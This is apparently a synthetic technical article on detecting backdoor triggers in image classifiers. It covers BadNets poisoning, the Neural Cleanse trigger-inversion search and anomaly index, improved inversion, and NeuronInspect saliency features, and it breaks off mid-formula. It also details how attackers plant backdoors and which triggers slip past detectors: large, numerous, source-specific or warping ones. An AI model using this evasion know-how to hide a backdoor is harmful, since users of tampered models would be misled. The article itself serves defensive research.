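# Detecting backdoor triggers in image classifiers from the spatial pattern of gradients and perturbations

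## Backdoors, triggers and the assumption that triggers are compact

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into the classifier and that appears only when the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier then returns a class the attacker chose, called the target class, but it classifies images without the trigger as its user expects. Some backdoors work on every image that contains the trigger, and others only on images from one source class. Many papers call backdoors "trojans".

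A user who receives a model from someone else may want to check it for a backdoor without knowing what the trigger looks like. One family of detectors does this using only the finished model. For each class, these detectors compute a map of the pixels that push the model towards that class. They raise an alarm if one class's map is unusually small, concentrated or fixed in position. This method relies on the compactness assumption, which is that attackers use triggers that cover a small, connected area in a stable position.

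### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, the first work on backdoors in image classifiers, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted them by poisoning the training data. They stamped a pattern on copies of a random fraction of the training images, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The network learned its ordinary task from the clean images and learned from the stamped ones to mislabel images that carry the pattern.

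The simplest case Gu and colleagues tested was a network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the digit images are always dark. They repeated the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of source and target digit. On clean images, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On images with the trigger, the network failed to output the attacker's target digit in at most 0.09% of cases. Later papers report this result as an attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

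The second case was closer to a real application. A system trained to find and classify US road signs learned to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each trigger, more than 90% of the altered stop signs were misclassified. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The system classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

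The three backdoored systems averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean signs, close to the 90.0% of the baseline system, which had no backdoor. However, the system with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the baseline. A user could have noticed that gap only by comparing the two systems, and a user who had the baseline would have little reason to use the backdoored one. The usual check, accuracy on held-out validation images, cannot reveal the backdoor itself because none of those images contains the trigger.

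Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the original trigger.

### What the inspector has to work with

*BadNets* describes two ways in which a backdoored model reaches its user. The user may pay a third party to train it, or may download a pre-trained model and adapt it. In both cases the attacker controls the training and the user sees only the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this position. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested backdoor detectors from 2020 onwards.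 The report says that organisations that acquire models from vendors and open repositories often have little or no view of the training data, so the model has to be checked after training.

The inspector therefore has the trained weights and can run the model on any image and compute gradients through it. The inspector usually also has some clean images with correct labels. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, lists these resources, plus the hardware to use them. The inspector has neither the training set nor any image that carries the trigger. This makes the problem harder than finding poisoned samples in a training set that the defender owns, or noticing suspicious inputs while the model is in use. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) also cover those two problems in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, their review of attacks and defences.

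A further difficulty is that someone can make a model err without tampering with it. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors and adversarial examples as behaviourally very similar. A patch that changes the model's answer may therefore be the trace of a planted trigger or an ordinary weakness of a clean network. Because finding such a patch proves little, the detectors compare the pattern for each class with the patterns for the others.

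### Gradients, perturbations and masks

The simplest map comes from a gradient. The model gives class y a score f(y, x) on image x. The gradient of this score with respect to the image has one number for every pixel value, which is the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. If the gradient at some pixel is 0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.03. Shown as an image, the gradient is a saliency map. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) justifies this map by a linear approximation. Near a given image, the score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the weights are given by the gradient.

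The gradient at an image without the trigger describes only the effect of small changes to that image, but a trigger may make a large change, such as turning a dark pixel white. Huang and colleagues say it is difficult to locate a trigger from a map of a clean image.

A universal perturbation is a single change v that makes the model misclassify most images x when they are altered to x + v. Gu and colleagues mention such perturbations in their review of earlier work, as flaws in models that nobody has tampered with. A detector can compute one for a suspect model and examine its shape.

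Masks suit triggers that cover part of the picture instead of adding to it. A mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern δ (delta) has the colours of the trigger. Stamping gives a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, with the same mask value for all colour channels. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the trigger. For a pixel with brightness 0.2 under a white trigger (δ = 1), a mask value of 0.5 gives 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.6. The early attacks used only mask values of 0 and 1. Such a trigger is a patch trigger if the ones fill a single small region. Wang and colleagues also allow values in between so that an optimiser can adjust the mask in small steps. Trigger inversion is the search for an m and a δ that, when applied to clean images, make the classifier assign them to a chosen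 class.

Saliency maps, universal perturbations and masks all have the shape of an image, so the same measures of size and arrangement apply to them. We refer to them all as perturbation maps below.

### Small, in one piece, at a stable place

Detectors need to assume something about the trigger because there are so many candidates. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, name the enormous search space as a major challenge of trigger inversion. In a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, for example, there are about 1.9 trillion ways to choose nine pixels, but only 64 of them form a solid 3 by 3 block. Assuming that the trigger is such a block therefore eliminates almost all the candidates, which helps only if the assumption is true.

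The oldest part of the assumption is that a trigger covers a small area, and Neural Cleanse, the first detector built on it, relies almost entirely on it. The usual reason is stealth. Wang and colleagues write that a trigger should be reasonably small to avoid detection. In the models they backdoored for their own tests, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, away from the face or the sign, and covered roughly 1% of the image (nearer 2% for the 4 by 4 square on the 28 by 28 digits). They also tested two models from another group whose triggers covered 7%.

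Stealth gives less reason than it seems to for assuming that triggers are compact, because a faint change spread over the whole image can avoid notice as well as a small patch can. Miller and colleagues describe both imperceptible patterns that resemble a watermark and visible patterns that nobody suspects, such as a pair of glasses on a face. Only the visible patterns have to be small or innocent-looking, and glasses look innocent without being especially small.

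The second claim is that the trigger forms one connected piece. Huang and colleagues observe that triggers in attacks of the time were usually "centralized" and did not scatter into separate pixels. Hu and colleagues likewise propose "topological simplicity" as a property to look for in a recovered trigger. The best reason to expect a connected trigger comes from physical attacks. Someone who wants to fool a camera in the street can put a single sticker on a sign, which is much easier than changing forty separate points, each at the right spot. This reason doesn't apply when the attacker submits image files and can edit any pixel. There were exceptions even among the early triggers, such as one of the two 7% triggers that Wang and colleagues tested, which consisted of text and a symbol.

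The third claim, that a trigger has a stable place, is the least clearly defined. In the digit experiments, the trigger sat at the same pixels in every image. If a model has learned to respond to those pixels, the map for the target class should highlight them whatever the image shows, and Huang and colleagues report that the target class's map persists across clean images. On the road signs, however, Gu and colleagues used each sign's bounding box to place the trigger, and scaled it with the sign. The trigger kept its place on the sign, but the sign appeared in different parts of the photograph, at several scales and angles. Averaging maps over whole photographs would therefore produce a blur, even though the trigger's position relative to the sign is fixed.

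Researchers assume that triggers are compact partly out of habit. They used small squares in corners as triggers for early backdoors because these were easy to make and describe, then built detectors and tested them on the same sort of trigger. Good results on these tests show that the detectors find compact triggers, but are no evidence of what an attacker would choose. *TABOR* (2019), which presents a later detector, reports that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and location varied. The TrojAI tests went further and included colour filters that alter the entire image, which Reese and colleagues say "challenge the localization assumption" of many detectors.

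### Measuring size and arrangement

Let M be a perturbation map with one value M(i, j) at row i and column j. Five statistics recur in the literature.

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of M. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals the number of pixels the trigger replaces. Wang and colleagues use the norm to measure trigger size.

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of horizontally or vertically neighbouring pixels. It is low for a map with few or gentle edges and high for a speckled one.

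The Laplacian compares each pixel with its surroundings. The four-neighbour version adds the values of the pixels above, below, left and right, then subtracts four times the value of the pixel itself. The result is zero wherever the map is flat. Huang and colleagues measure smoothness with the L1 norm of the Laplacian, which is the sum of its absolute values over the map, so a lower number means a smoother map.

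The number of connected components is the number of separate groups of touching marked pixels. Counting them requires deciding whether pixels that touch only at a corner are connected and, if the map has intermediate values, choosing a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. *BadNets* gives a small "x" as an example of a trigger. An "x" drawn on 3 by 3 pixels has one component if corner contact counts and five if it does not.

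The energy of the strongest window is the largest sum of squared values in any window of the map of a fixed size, such as 3 by 3. Dividing it by the sum of squares over the entire map gives that window's share of the total energy.

A small example shows how these measures differ. The table compares three maps, each on a 10 by 10 grid of zeros. The first has nine pixels set to 1 in a solid 3 by 3 block away from the border. The second has nine isolated pixels set to 1, at rows and columns 2, 5 and 8. The third, in the last column, has a 6 by 6 block of pixels set to 0.25, away from the border.

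| Statistic | 3 by 3 block of ones | Nine isolated ones | 6 by 6 block at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels touched | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| L1 norm | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total variation | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| L1 norm of the Laplacian | 24 | 72 | 12 |
| Connected components | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Energy of the strongest 3 by 3 window | 9 | 1 | 0.56 |

The block's total variation is 12, the number of pixel edges where a one meets a zero. An isolated pixel has four such edges, so nine isolated pixels have 36. For the Laplacian, an isolated pixel contributes 4 at its own position and 1 at each of its four neighbours, which makes 8 per pixel and 72 for all nine. In the block, the centre contributes 0, the four pixels in the middle of the sides 1 each, the four corners 2 each, and the twelve zeros bordering the block 1 each, for a total of 24.

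The L1 norm, which measures only area here, is 9 for both the block and the scattered pixels, so a detector that uses it alone cannot tell the two maps apart. All the other statistics differ between the maps, total variation and the Laplacian norm by a factor of three, and the component count and the window energy by a factor of nine.

The faint 6 by 6 block shows the opposite error, in which a spread-out patch is scored as compact. Its L1 norm is again 9, although it touches four times as many pixels, because the norm depends on opacity as well as area. Its edges are weak, so it has the lowest total variation and the lowest Laplacian norm of the three maps, and both measures rank it as the most compact. Only the window energy ranks it last, at 0.56, a quarter of the map's total energy of 2.25. No single statistic captures what people mean by compact, so several of the later detectors combine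 two or more.

None of these numbers measures whether the location is stable across images, because moving the 3 by 3 block elsewhere in the interior of the grid would leave its whole column unchanged. To test stability, a detector must compute maps for several images and compare where the high values appear.

### From a score per class to a verdict on the model

Each statistic gives one score per class, and the inspector must decide whether the lowest score is low enough to suggest a backdoor. Fixed thresholds work poorly because the typical size of a map depends on the image format, the task and the network. The common solution is to compare the classes of one model with each other. This requires no second model, but Wang and colleagues state that it assumes most classes are free of backdoors.

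The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Take the median of all class scores, compute how far each score lies from it, ignoring the sign, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of class c with score s(c) is then

anomaly index(c) = |s(c) − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 / 0.6745 is 1.4826. Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both flag a class when its index exceeds 2, and they consider only classes below the median, where a compact trigger should lie.

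Suppose the ten classes of a model have L1 norms of 20, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69, and the median distance from it is 6.5, which becomes 9.64 when multiplied by the factor. The class at 20 lies 49 below the median and gets an index of 5.1, while the next lowest, at 60, gets 0.9. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the class at 20 would reach only about 2.8, because its own extreme value lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation, whereas a single outlier has little effect on the median and the MAD.

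The number of classes limits how well the index works. In a model with two classes, both scores are equally far from the median, so both indices are always 0.67, below the threshold of 2, even if the model has a backdoor. With three classes, the scale depends on a single gap between two scores. With many classes, false alarms become more likely. Wang and colleagues equate an index above 2 with a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, but each additional class is another chance for a false alarm. If the scores of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of its classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. The chance of at least one false alarm would be around 21% for ten independent classes and 63% for 43. Real scores are neither normal nor independent, and Wang and colleagues note that the L1 norms are non-negative and asymmetric,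 so the true rate of false alarms should be measured on clean models.

Researchers compare detectors by running them on a collection of clean and backdoored models and reporting the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an expected AUC of 0.5. For example, if two backdoored models score 5.1 and 1.8 and three clean models score 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

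TrojAI first scored detectors by the cross-entropy between their stated probabilities and the truth, which penalises confident errors heavily. Reese and colleagues recount that early detectors often gave the right answer but with badly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent much of their time on calibration and learned to clip extreme values. The programme later made AUC its main metric for detection because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

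That is also AUC's weakness for a user with one model to judge. Suppose a detector gives every clean model an anomaly index between 3 and 4 and every backdoored model an index above 4. Its AUC is 1, but at the usual threshold of 2 it flags every model as backdoored. Miller and colleagues therefore emphasize the true positive rate (the share of attacked cases in which the detector raises an alarm) and the false positive rate (the share of clean cases in which it does), both of which depend on the threshold.

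## The smallest patch for each class: Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, treats every class as a possible target class. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign clean images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. Several later detectors, including TABOR, build on this search, so its errors can affect their results too.

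### The shortcut argument

Wang and colleagues reason from what a trigger does. If stamping a trigger on any image sends it to class t, then a change no larger than the trigger is enough to reach t from every other class. A network without a backdoor has no such shortcut, and turning every kind of road sign into a stop sign should require changing much more of the image. Write d(i) for the smallest change that sends the images of all other classes to class i, and |T| for the size of the trigger. The argument is then

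d(t) ≤ |T| ≪ d(i) for every clean class i

where ≪ means "much smaller than".

The first inequality holds almost by definition, because the trigger is one of the changes that reach t, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. This argument is exact only if the trigger works on every image, and the triggers in the four models that Wang and colleagues backdoored themselves worked on 97.0% to 99.9% of test images. The second inequality is an assumption about both the attacker and the clean classes. It fails if the trigger is large or if a clean class needs only a small patch.

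### The search for one class

To estimate d(t), the method adjusts a mask m and a pattern δ together by gradient descent. It minimises

loss(t, x′) + λ · |m|

averaged over the clean images x. Here x′ is the image with the pattern stamped through the mask, and |m| is the L1 norm of the mask. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. It is 2.30 when that probability is 0.1 and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

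The weight λ (lambda) sets how much each pixel in the mask adds to the total loss. At λ = 0.01, removing ten fully opaque pixels from the mask lowers the second term by 0.1, so the total loss falls if the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.1. The patch stays needlessly large if λ is too low, and the mask shrinks until the patch no longer works if λ is too high. The right value differs between models and even between classes, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the clean images misclassified. They report that detection isn't sensitive to the exact percentage.

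In the published code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*), λ starts at 0, so the optimiser first searches for any patch that works. Once the success rate has stayed at 99% or more for ten steps, the program sets λ to a small value that the user chooses. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after every further ten steps in a row at or above 99%, and divides it by about 1.84 after ten in a row below 99%. It stores the smallest mask that has reached 99% so far. By default, the search ends early once λ has gone both up and down and the best mask has shrunk by no more than 1% for 20 steps. If no mask reaches 99%, the program returns the last one, whose norm is not really comparable with those of other classes.

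Because the rule forces nearly every search to succeed, the success rate of the recovered patch can't show whether a class has a backdoor, and only the size of the mask can. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports an example with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Neural Cleanse found patches with success rates between 99.3% and 99.6% for the class under examination in a clean model and in four backdoored ones.

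The method repeats the search for every class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. On YouTube Face, a set of video stills of 1,283 people, one search took 14.6 seconds on average, and searching all the classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For the largest networks Wang and colleagues tested, a full analysis could take up to 17 days.

They therefore added a faster version that ranks the classes by norm from the early steps of each search. After about ten steps, around 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks stayed the same from one step to the next, and most changes were in the lower ranks. The program then completes the search only for these 100 and another 100 chosen at random to estimate how much clean classes vary. On YouTube Face, this reduced the time to 1.3 hours and changed the target class's anomaly index from 3.91 to 3.92.

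### A worked example with 43 traffic signs

Once every class has a mask, the method computes the anomaly index of each norm and flags classes that lie more than 2 below the median. The public code comes with a backdoored classifier to try this on. It was trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The median of the 43 norms is 64.47, and the median absolute deviation, already multiplied by 1.4826, is 13.24. Class 33 has the smallest mask, with a norm of 16.12. Its index is

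(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

Neural Cleanse flags no other class. A norm of 16.12 is close to the area of a 4 by 4 square, the trigger that Wang and colleagues used in their own GTSRB experiments. The median class needs a mask with four times that norm, equivalent to covering about 6% of the image at full opacity.

The threshold index of 2 corresponds to a mask norm of 64.47 − 2 · 13.24, or about 38 pixels. In this model, the test flags any class whose mask has a smaller norm, whether or not the class has a backdoor.

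### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four of them by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. These models classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), GTSRB signs, the faces in YouTube Face, and the faces of 65 public figures in the PubFig dataset. Another research group made the other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, which recognise 2,622 people. That group designed the triggers to make particular neurons respond strongly.

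All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. Those searches used the training images, which an inspector normally lacks. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with half of the held-out test images, and all the models stayed on the same side of those thresholds.

The separation between clean and backdoored models is complete, but the number of models is small. Both Trojan models derive from the same clean network, so there are only five clean networks. A detector that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still have about a one in six chance of passing all five.

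Identifying the target class was harder than identifying the backdoored model. In four of the six models, the method flagged only the target class. It also flagged one clean class in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because the wrongly flagged classes are easier to reach than the others and a user may want to know about them. The 23 classes are 1.8% of the clean classes in YouTube Face, slightly less than the 2.3% expected by chance if the norms were normally distributed.

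In the clean version of the same model, however, no class had an index above 2, although the same calculation predicts about 30 would. The norms are therefore far from normally distributed, which undermines the claim by Wang and colleagues that a model with an index above 3 has a more than 99.7% probability of being infected.

Neural Cleanse also detected every backdoor when Wang and colleagues used less regular patches. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in the four models they had made, and tried triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB. These tests varied the trigger's colour and outline, but every trigger was still compact, and the method depends on compactness.

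### The recovered patch and the planted trigger

The search returns a patch as well as a number, but the patch may differ from the attacker's trigger. The table compares the L1 norm of each planted trigger with that of the mask the search recovered.

| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered mask | Recovered / planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
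| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

In the four models with a white square, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the planted one and looked roughly similar, but some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many weren't white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences: the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, and the penalty on the mask removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. On PubFig, less than a third of the square's area was enough to activate it.

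The match is much worse for the two Trojan models. The recovered patches looked different from the planted triggers and lay in a different part of the image. Their norms were also smaller than those of the planted triggers, by 11 times for Trojan Square and 6 times for Trojan Watermark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the other group built the backdoors, which was to tie a trigger to particular neurons. They say this also affected other neurons, so a wider range of patterns could activate the backdoor, and the search found a small one.

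For each model, Wang and colleagues also compared the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the recovered patch with the 1% that mattered most for the planted trigger. They divided the number of neurons that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the models with a white square, but only 0.10 for Trojan Square and 0.12 for Trojan Watermark, so in those two models the recovered patch and the planted trigger led to the same wrong answer through largely different neurons.

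The difference matters when someone uses the recovered patch to repair a model. Wang and colleagues disabled 30% of the neurons in that layer of Trojan Square, starting with those that responded most to the recovered patch. The success rate of the recovered patch fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A user who tested the repair only with the recovered patch would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

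Retraining the network to give correct answers despite the recovered patch worked much better, reducing the planted trigger's success to 3.7%. But retraining on clean images alone had already reduced it to 10.9%, so this doesn't show that the two patches are equivalent. In the models with a white square, the trigger still worked on more than 93% of images after retraining on clean images, but on less than 7% after retraining with the recovered patch, so the recovered patch clearly carried useful information about the trigger in those models.

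The search therefore finds a small patch that is enough to make the classifier predict the class, but this may not be the patch the attacker planted. This often helps detection, because a recovered patch smaller than the trigger makes the target class stand out more. However, an inspector can't confidently infer the trigger's shape or position from the patch, or assume that the trigger was compact because the patch is.

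### How large a trigger can be

Wang and colleagues tested how large a trigger they could detect on GTSRB by enlarging the white square from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%). The recovered mask grew with the trigger. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels (19% of the image), the target class's mask norm fell within the range of the clean classes and the anomaly index dropped below 2. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

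The ceiling differs between models because the method has no absolute notion of a small patch. It flags a class when

|m| < median − 2 · (scaled MAD)

If most classes are clean, both terms on the right depend mainly on the clean classes. A higher median raises the threshold, so the test can flag larger trigger patches, but a wider spread lowers it, even if the typical clean patch is large. In the GTSRB example, a scaled MAD of 32.3 instead of 13.24 would put the threshold slightly below zero, and the test couldn't flag any class, however small its patch.

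Wang and colleagues explain the median by how distinct the classes are. When images of different classes look very different, a patch must override more of the picture to make them all look like one class. They expect the required patch size to increase with the number of classes, which fits the high ceiling on YouTube Face. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because GTSRB has four times as many classes as MNIST and almost the same ceiling.

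A 14 by 14 square has 196 pixels, far more than the threshold of 38 in the worked example, but the threshold applies to the recovered mask, which can be much smaller than the trigger. The norms of clean classes also vary from one trained model to another. Researchers therefore can't calculate the largest detectable trigger from those norms alone. They have to plant triggers of different sizes and run the search, as Wang and colleagues did.

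They note that a larger trigger is usually easier for people to see, but that is little help in an automated system.

### Several infected classes and selected source classes

The outlier test also requires most classes to be clean. Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for several target classes in one model. The method worked with up to 3 of the 10 classes targeted on MNIST, 8 of 43 on GTSRB, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. An attacker could exceed these limits on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, where the networks could learn a trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images.

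The failure is statistical, since each low norm can lower the median and increase the typical distance from it. In the previous section's example of ten norms, one class at 20 among clean classes between 60 and 80 had an index of 5.1. If the three lowest clean classes also drop to 20, the index falls to 3.3. With a fifth class at 20, it falls to 0.67 and the test flags nothing. Real norms are less tidy, which probably explains why the MNIST test failed as soon as a fourth class had a trigger.

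The search still worked in these models. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues recovered a patch for every infected class, each smaller than any clean class's patch. A person looking at the sorted norms or the patches might have noticed the two groups that the anomaly index did not detect. But they would have to judge where one group ends, and if every class has a trigger, there is no second group to compare with.

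A model can also have several triggers for the same target class. Wang and colleagues backdoored a GTSRB model with nine triggers, each a white square at a different position in the image, that all led to one class. A single search recovered only one of them, so a repair based on it left the others active. After three rounds of searching and retraining, each of the nine worked on less than 5% of images.

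The standard search looks for a patch that moves images from all other classes into the target class. If a backdoor is limited to certain source classes, its trigger doesn't do this, so the shortcut argument no longer limits the size of the patch that the search finds. Wang and colleagues instead search separately for each pair of source and target class, then look for outliers among the pairs. This worked in their test on MNIST with a backdoor for a single pair.

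The main obstacle is computing time. A model with N classes has N · (N − 1) ordered pairs, or 90 for MNIST, 1,806 for GTSRB and more than 1.6 million for YouTube Face. At 14.6 seconds per search, YouTube Face would take about nine months on one processor. Wang and colleagues suggest testing groups of classes together and dividing them step by step, which would multiply the original computing time by log N instead of N, but they left the evaluation to future work.

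### A search without a mask

So far we have assumed that the search comes close to the smallest patch, but gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, whose norm is only an upper bound on d(t). If this happens for the target class, its patch looks as large as those of the clean classes, and the method misses the backdoor.

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues argued that this happens often and blamed the multiplication of mask and pattern. The formula for a stamped pixel, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ, suggests why. The pixel changes at the rate m as the colour δ changes, and at the rate δ − x as the mask value m changes. A small mask value can therefore stall the colour, since at m = 0.05 only a twentieth of the pixel's gradient reaches δ. A colour close to that of the image can likewise stall the mask, because almost no gradient reaches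 m.

The typical result is many faint changes. Tao and colleagues searched for a patch that makes a clean classifier label planes as dogs on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The mask from Neural Cleanse altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. Many of its values were below 0.1, but the patch needed some of these faint pixels to work. When Tao and colleagues removed the weakest ones step by step, the success rate fell quickly once about 150 pixels were left. Their own method found a patch of 39 pixels that worked on 83% of the images.

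That method drops the mask and adjusts the change to each pixel directly. It gives every pixel value two unbounded variables, a for brightening and b for darkening, and computes

x′ = clip(x + 255 · h(a) − 255 · h(b)), with h(u) = ½ · (tanh(u) + 1)

The function h is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and "clip" limits the result to the valid brightness range. Out of 255 brightness levels, the change is 0.6 at u = −3, 127.5 at u = 0 and 254.4 at u = 3. The search minimises the cross-entropy plus a weighted penalty. The penalty is the sum over all pixels of the largest h(a/10) among the three colour channels plus the largest h(b/10). As in Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts the weight according to the success rate.

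The curve's flat ends make the patches small. An unneeded pixel can settle at one end, where its change stays close to zero despite small movements of a and b. A useful pixel can settle at the other end, where its change is as large as possible, so a few strong changes replace many faint ones. Because the curve is continuous, a pixel can still move away from either end if that lowers the loss.

Two variables are necessary because a single tanh(u) running from full darkening to full brightening would have its steepest slope exactly where the change is zero. Few pixels would stay there. *Better Trigger Inversion* (2022), the supplement to the paper, tests this on the same pair of classes, with ten runs for each version:

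| Version of the search | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7 | 80.1% |
| Without tanh in the penalty | 46.4 | 79.7% |
| Brightening only | 84.5 | 72.6% |
| One variable for both directions | 1,024 | 91.0% |

When the search used one variable for both brightening and darkening, it changed every pixel in the image. Most of the improvement therefore comes from separating the two, with a little from the shape of the penalty.

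The advantage was largest on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, here using images of 224 by 224 pixels. Tao and colleagues compared the methods on eight pairs of source and target class in a clean network. Neural Cleanse changed between about 25,700 and 29,200 pixels, roughly half of the image, and its patches worked on 42% of new images on average. The new method changed between 432 and 822 pixels, and its patches worked on 62%. It took less than five minutes per patch, compared with about nine for Neural Cleanse. Its patches were smaller by a factor of 32 to 61 for these pairs and 19 to 53 for ten further pairs in the supplement, which is less than the two orders of magnitude Tao and colleagues describe.

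Even these factors overstate the difference for detection, because they are based on the number of pixels that change at all. Neural Cleanse minimises the mask's L1 norm, in which ten pixels at an opacity of 0.1 count as one, and its outlier test uses the same norm. By that measure, the older patches were only moderately larger on a clean CIFAR-10 network. The supplement reports that, averaged over all pairs of classes, the Neural Cleanse mask had a norm of 53.5 and the new method changed 43.9 pixels.

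The effect on detection depended on the type of trigger. Tao and colleagues downloaded four models with the WaNet backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. Neural Cleanse missed all four, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. The new search detected them all, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. They say the networks had learned to respond to simple features of the warping, such as curly lines, that a small patch could imitate. They report no indices for clean models in this comparison, so it doesn't show how often the new search would flag a clean model by mistake.

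The gain on patch triggers was slight. Tao and colleagues took 100 models from each of rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, half clean and half backdoored with polygon triggers. They ran K-Arm, a detector that uses the search from Neural Cleanse but concentrates it on the most promising classes, and then replaced only the search. Accuracy stayed at 85% in round 2 and rose from 91% to 92% in round 3 and from 87% to 89% in round 4. In total, three more of the 300 models were classified correctly.

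One likely reason is that a better search also finds smaller patches for clean classes. The network in which 39 pixels were enough to turn planes into dogs had no backdoor. The outlier test depends on the gap in patch size between the target class and the others, which widens only if the target class's patch shrinks more than theirs.

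## Reading the gradient directly: NeuronInspect

Most of the computation in Neural Cleanse is in its search, which takes many optimisation steps for every class. NeuronInspect, which Huang and colleagues published in 2019, instead computes a saliency map for each class on clean images, reduces the maps to one number per class and tests whether one of these numbers is an outlier. This identifies a suspicious class but doesn't produce a trigger patch to examine or use to repair the model.

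### A map for each class from clean images

A classifier normally ends with a softmax, a function that turns class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Huang and colleagues remove it and compute the gradient of the raw score. The probability of a class can rise because its own score rises or because the scores of other classes fall, so a gradient map of the probability would mix evidence for the class with evidence against other classes.

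Huang and colleagues also change the gradient computation by setting negative values to zero during backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation adds up a pixel's positive and negative effects along every path through the network. Suppose a pixel raises the score at a rate of 0.5 through one hidden unit and lowers it at a rate of 0.4 through another. The true gradient is 0.1, but the clipped one is 0.5. The resulting map, which they call "rectified saliency", shows which pixels support the class through some part of the network, but no longer measures how the score changes with each pixel.

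A trigger might not show up on such a map. Many image classifiers contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, and these units pass no gradient back while their output is zero. If the units that respond to the trigger are inactive on a clean image, they contribute nothing to the map.

A network that sends images with the trigger to one kind of traffic sign must still recognise genuine signs of that kind, so the map for that target class should show their ordinary features as well as the trigger. Neural Cleanse largely avoids this problem because its penalty removes pixels that the patch can do without, but a gradient has no comparable step to remove the ordinary features.

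### Three features and a weighted sum

Let M be the map of one class on one image, and M₁ to Mₖ the maps of that class on k different clean images. The three features are

sparseness = ‖M‖₁ = Σ |M(i, j)|

smoothness = ‖M ⊛ L‖₁

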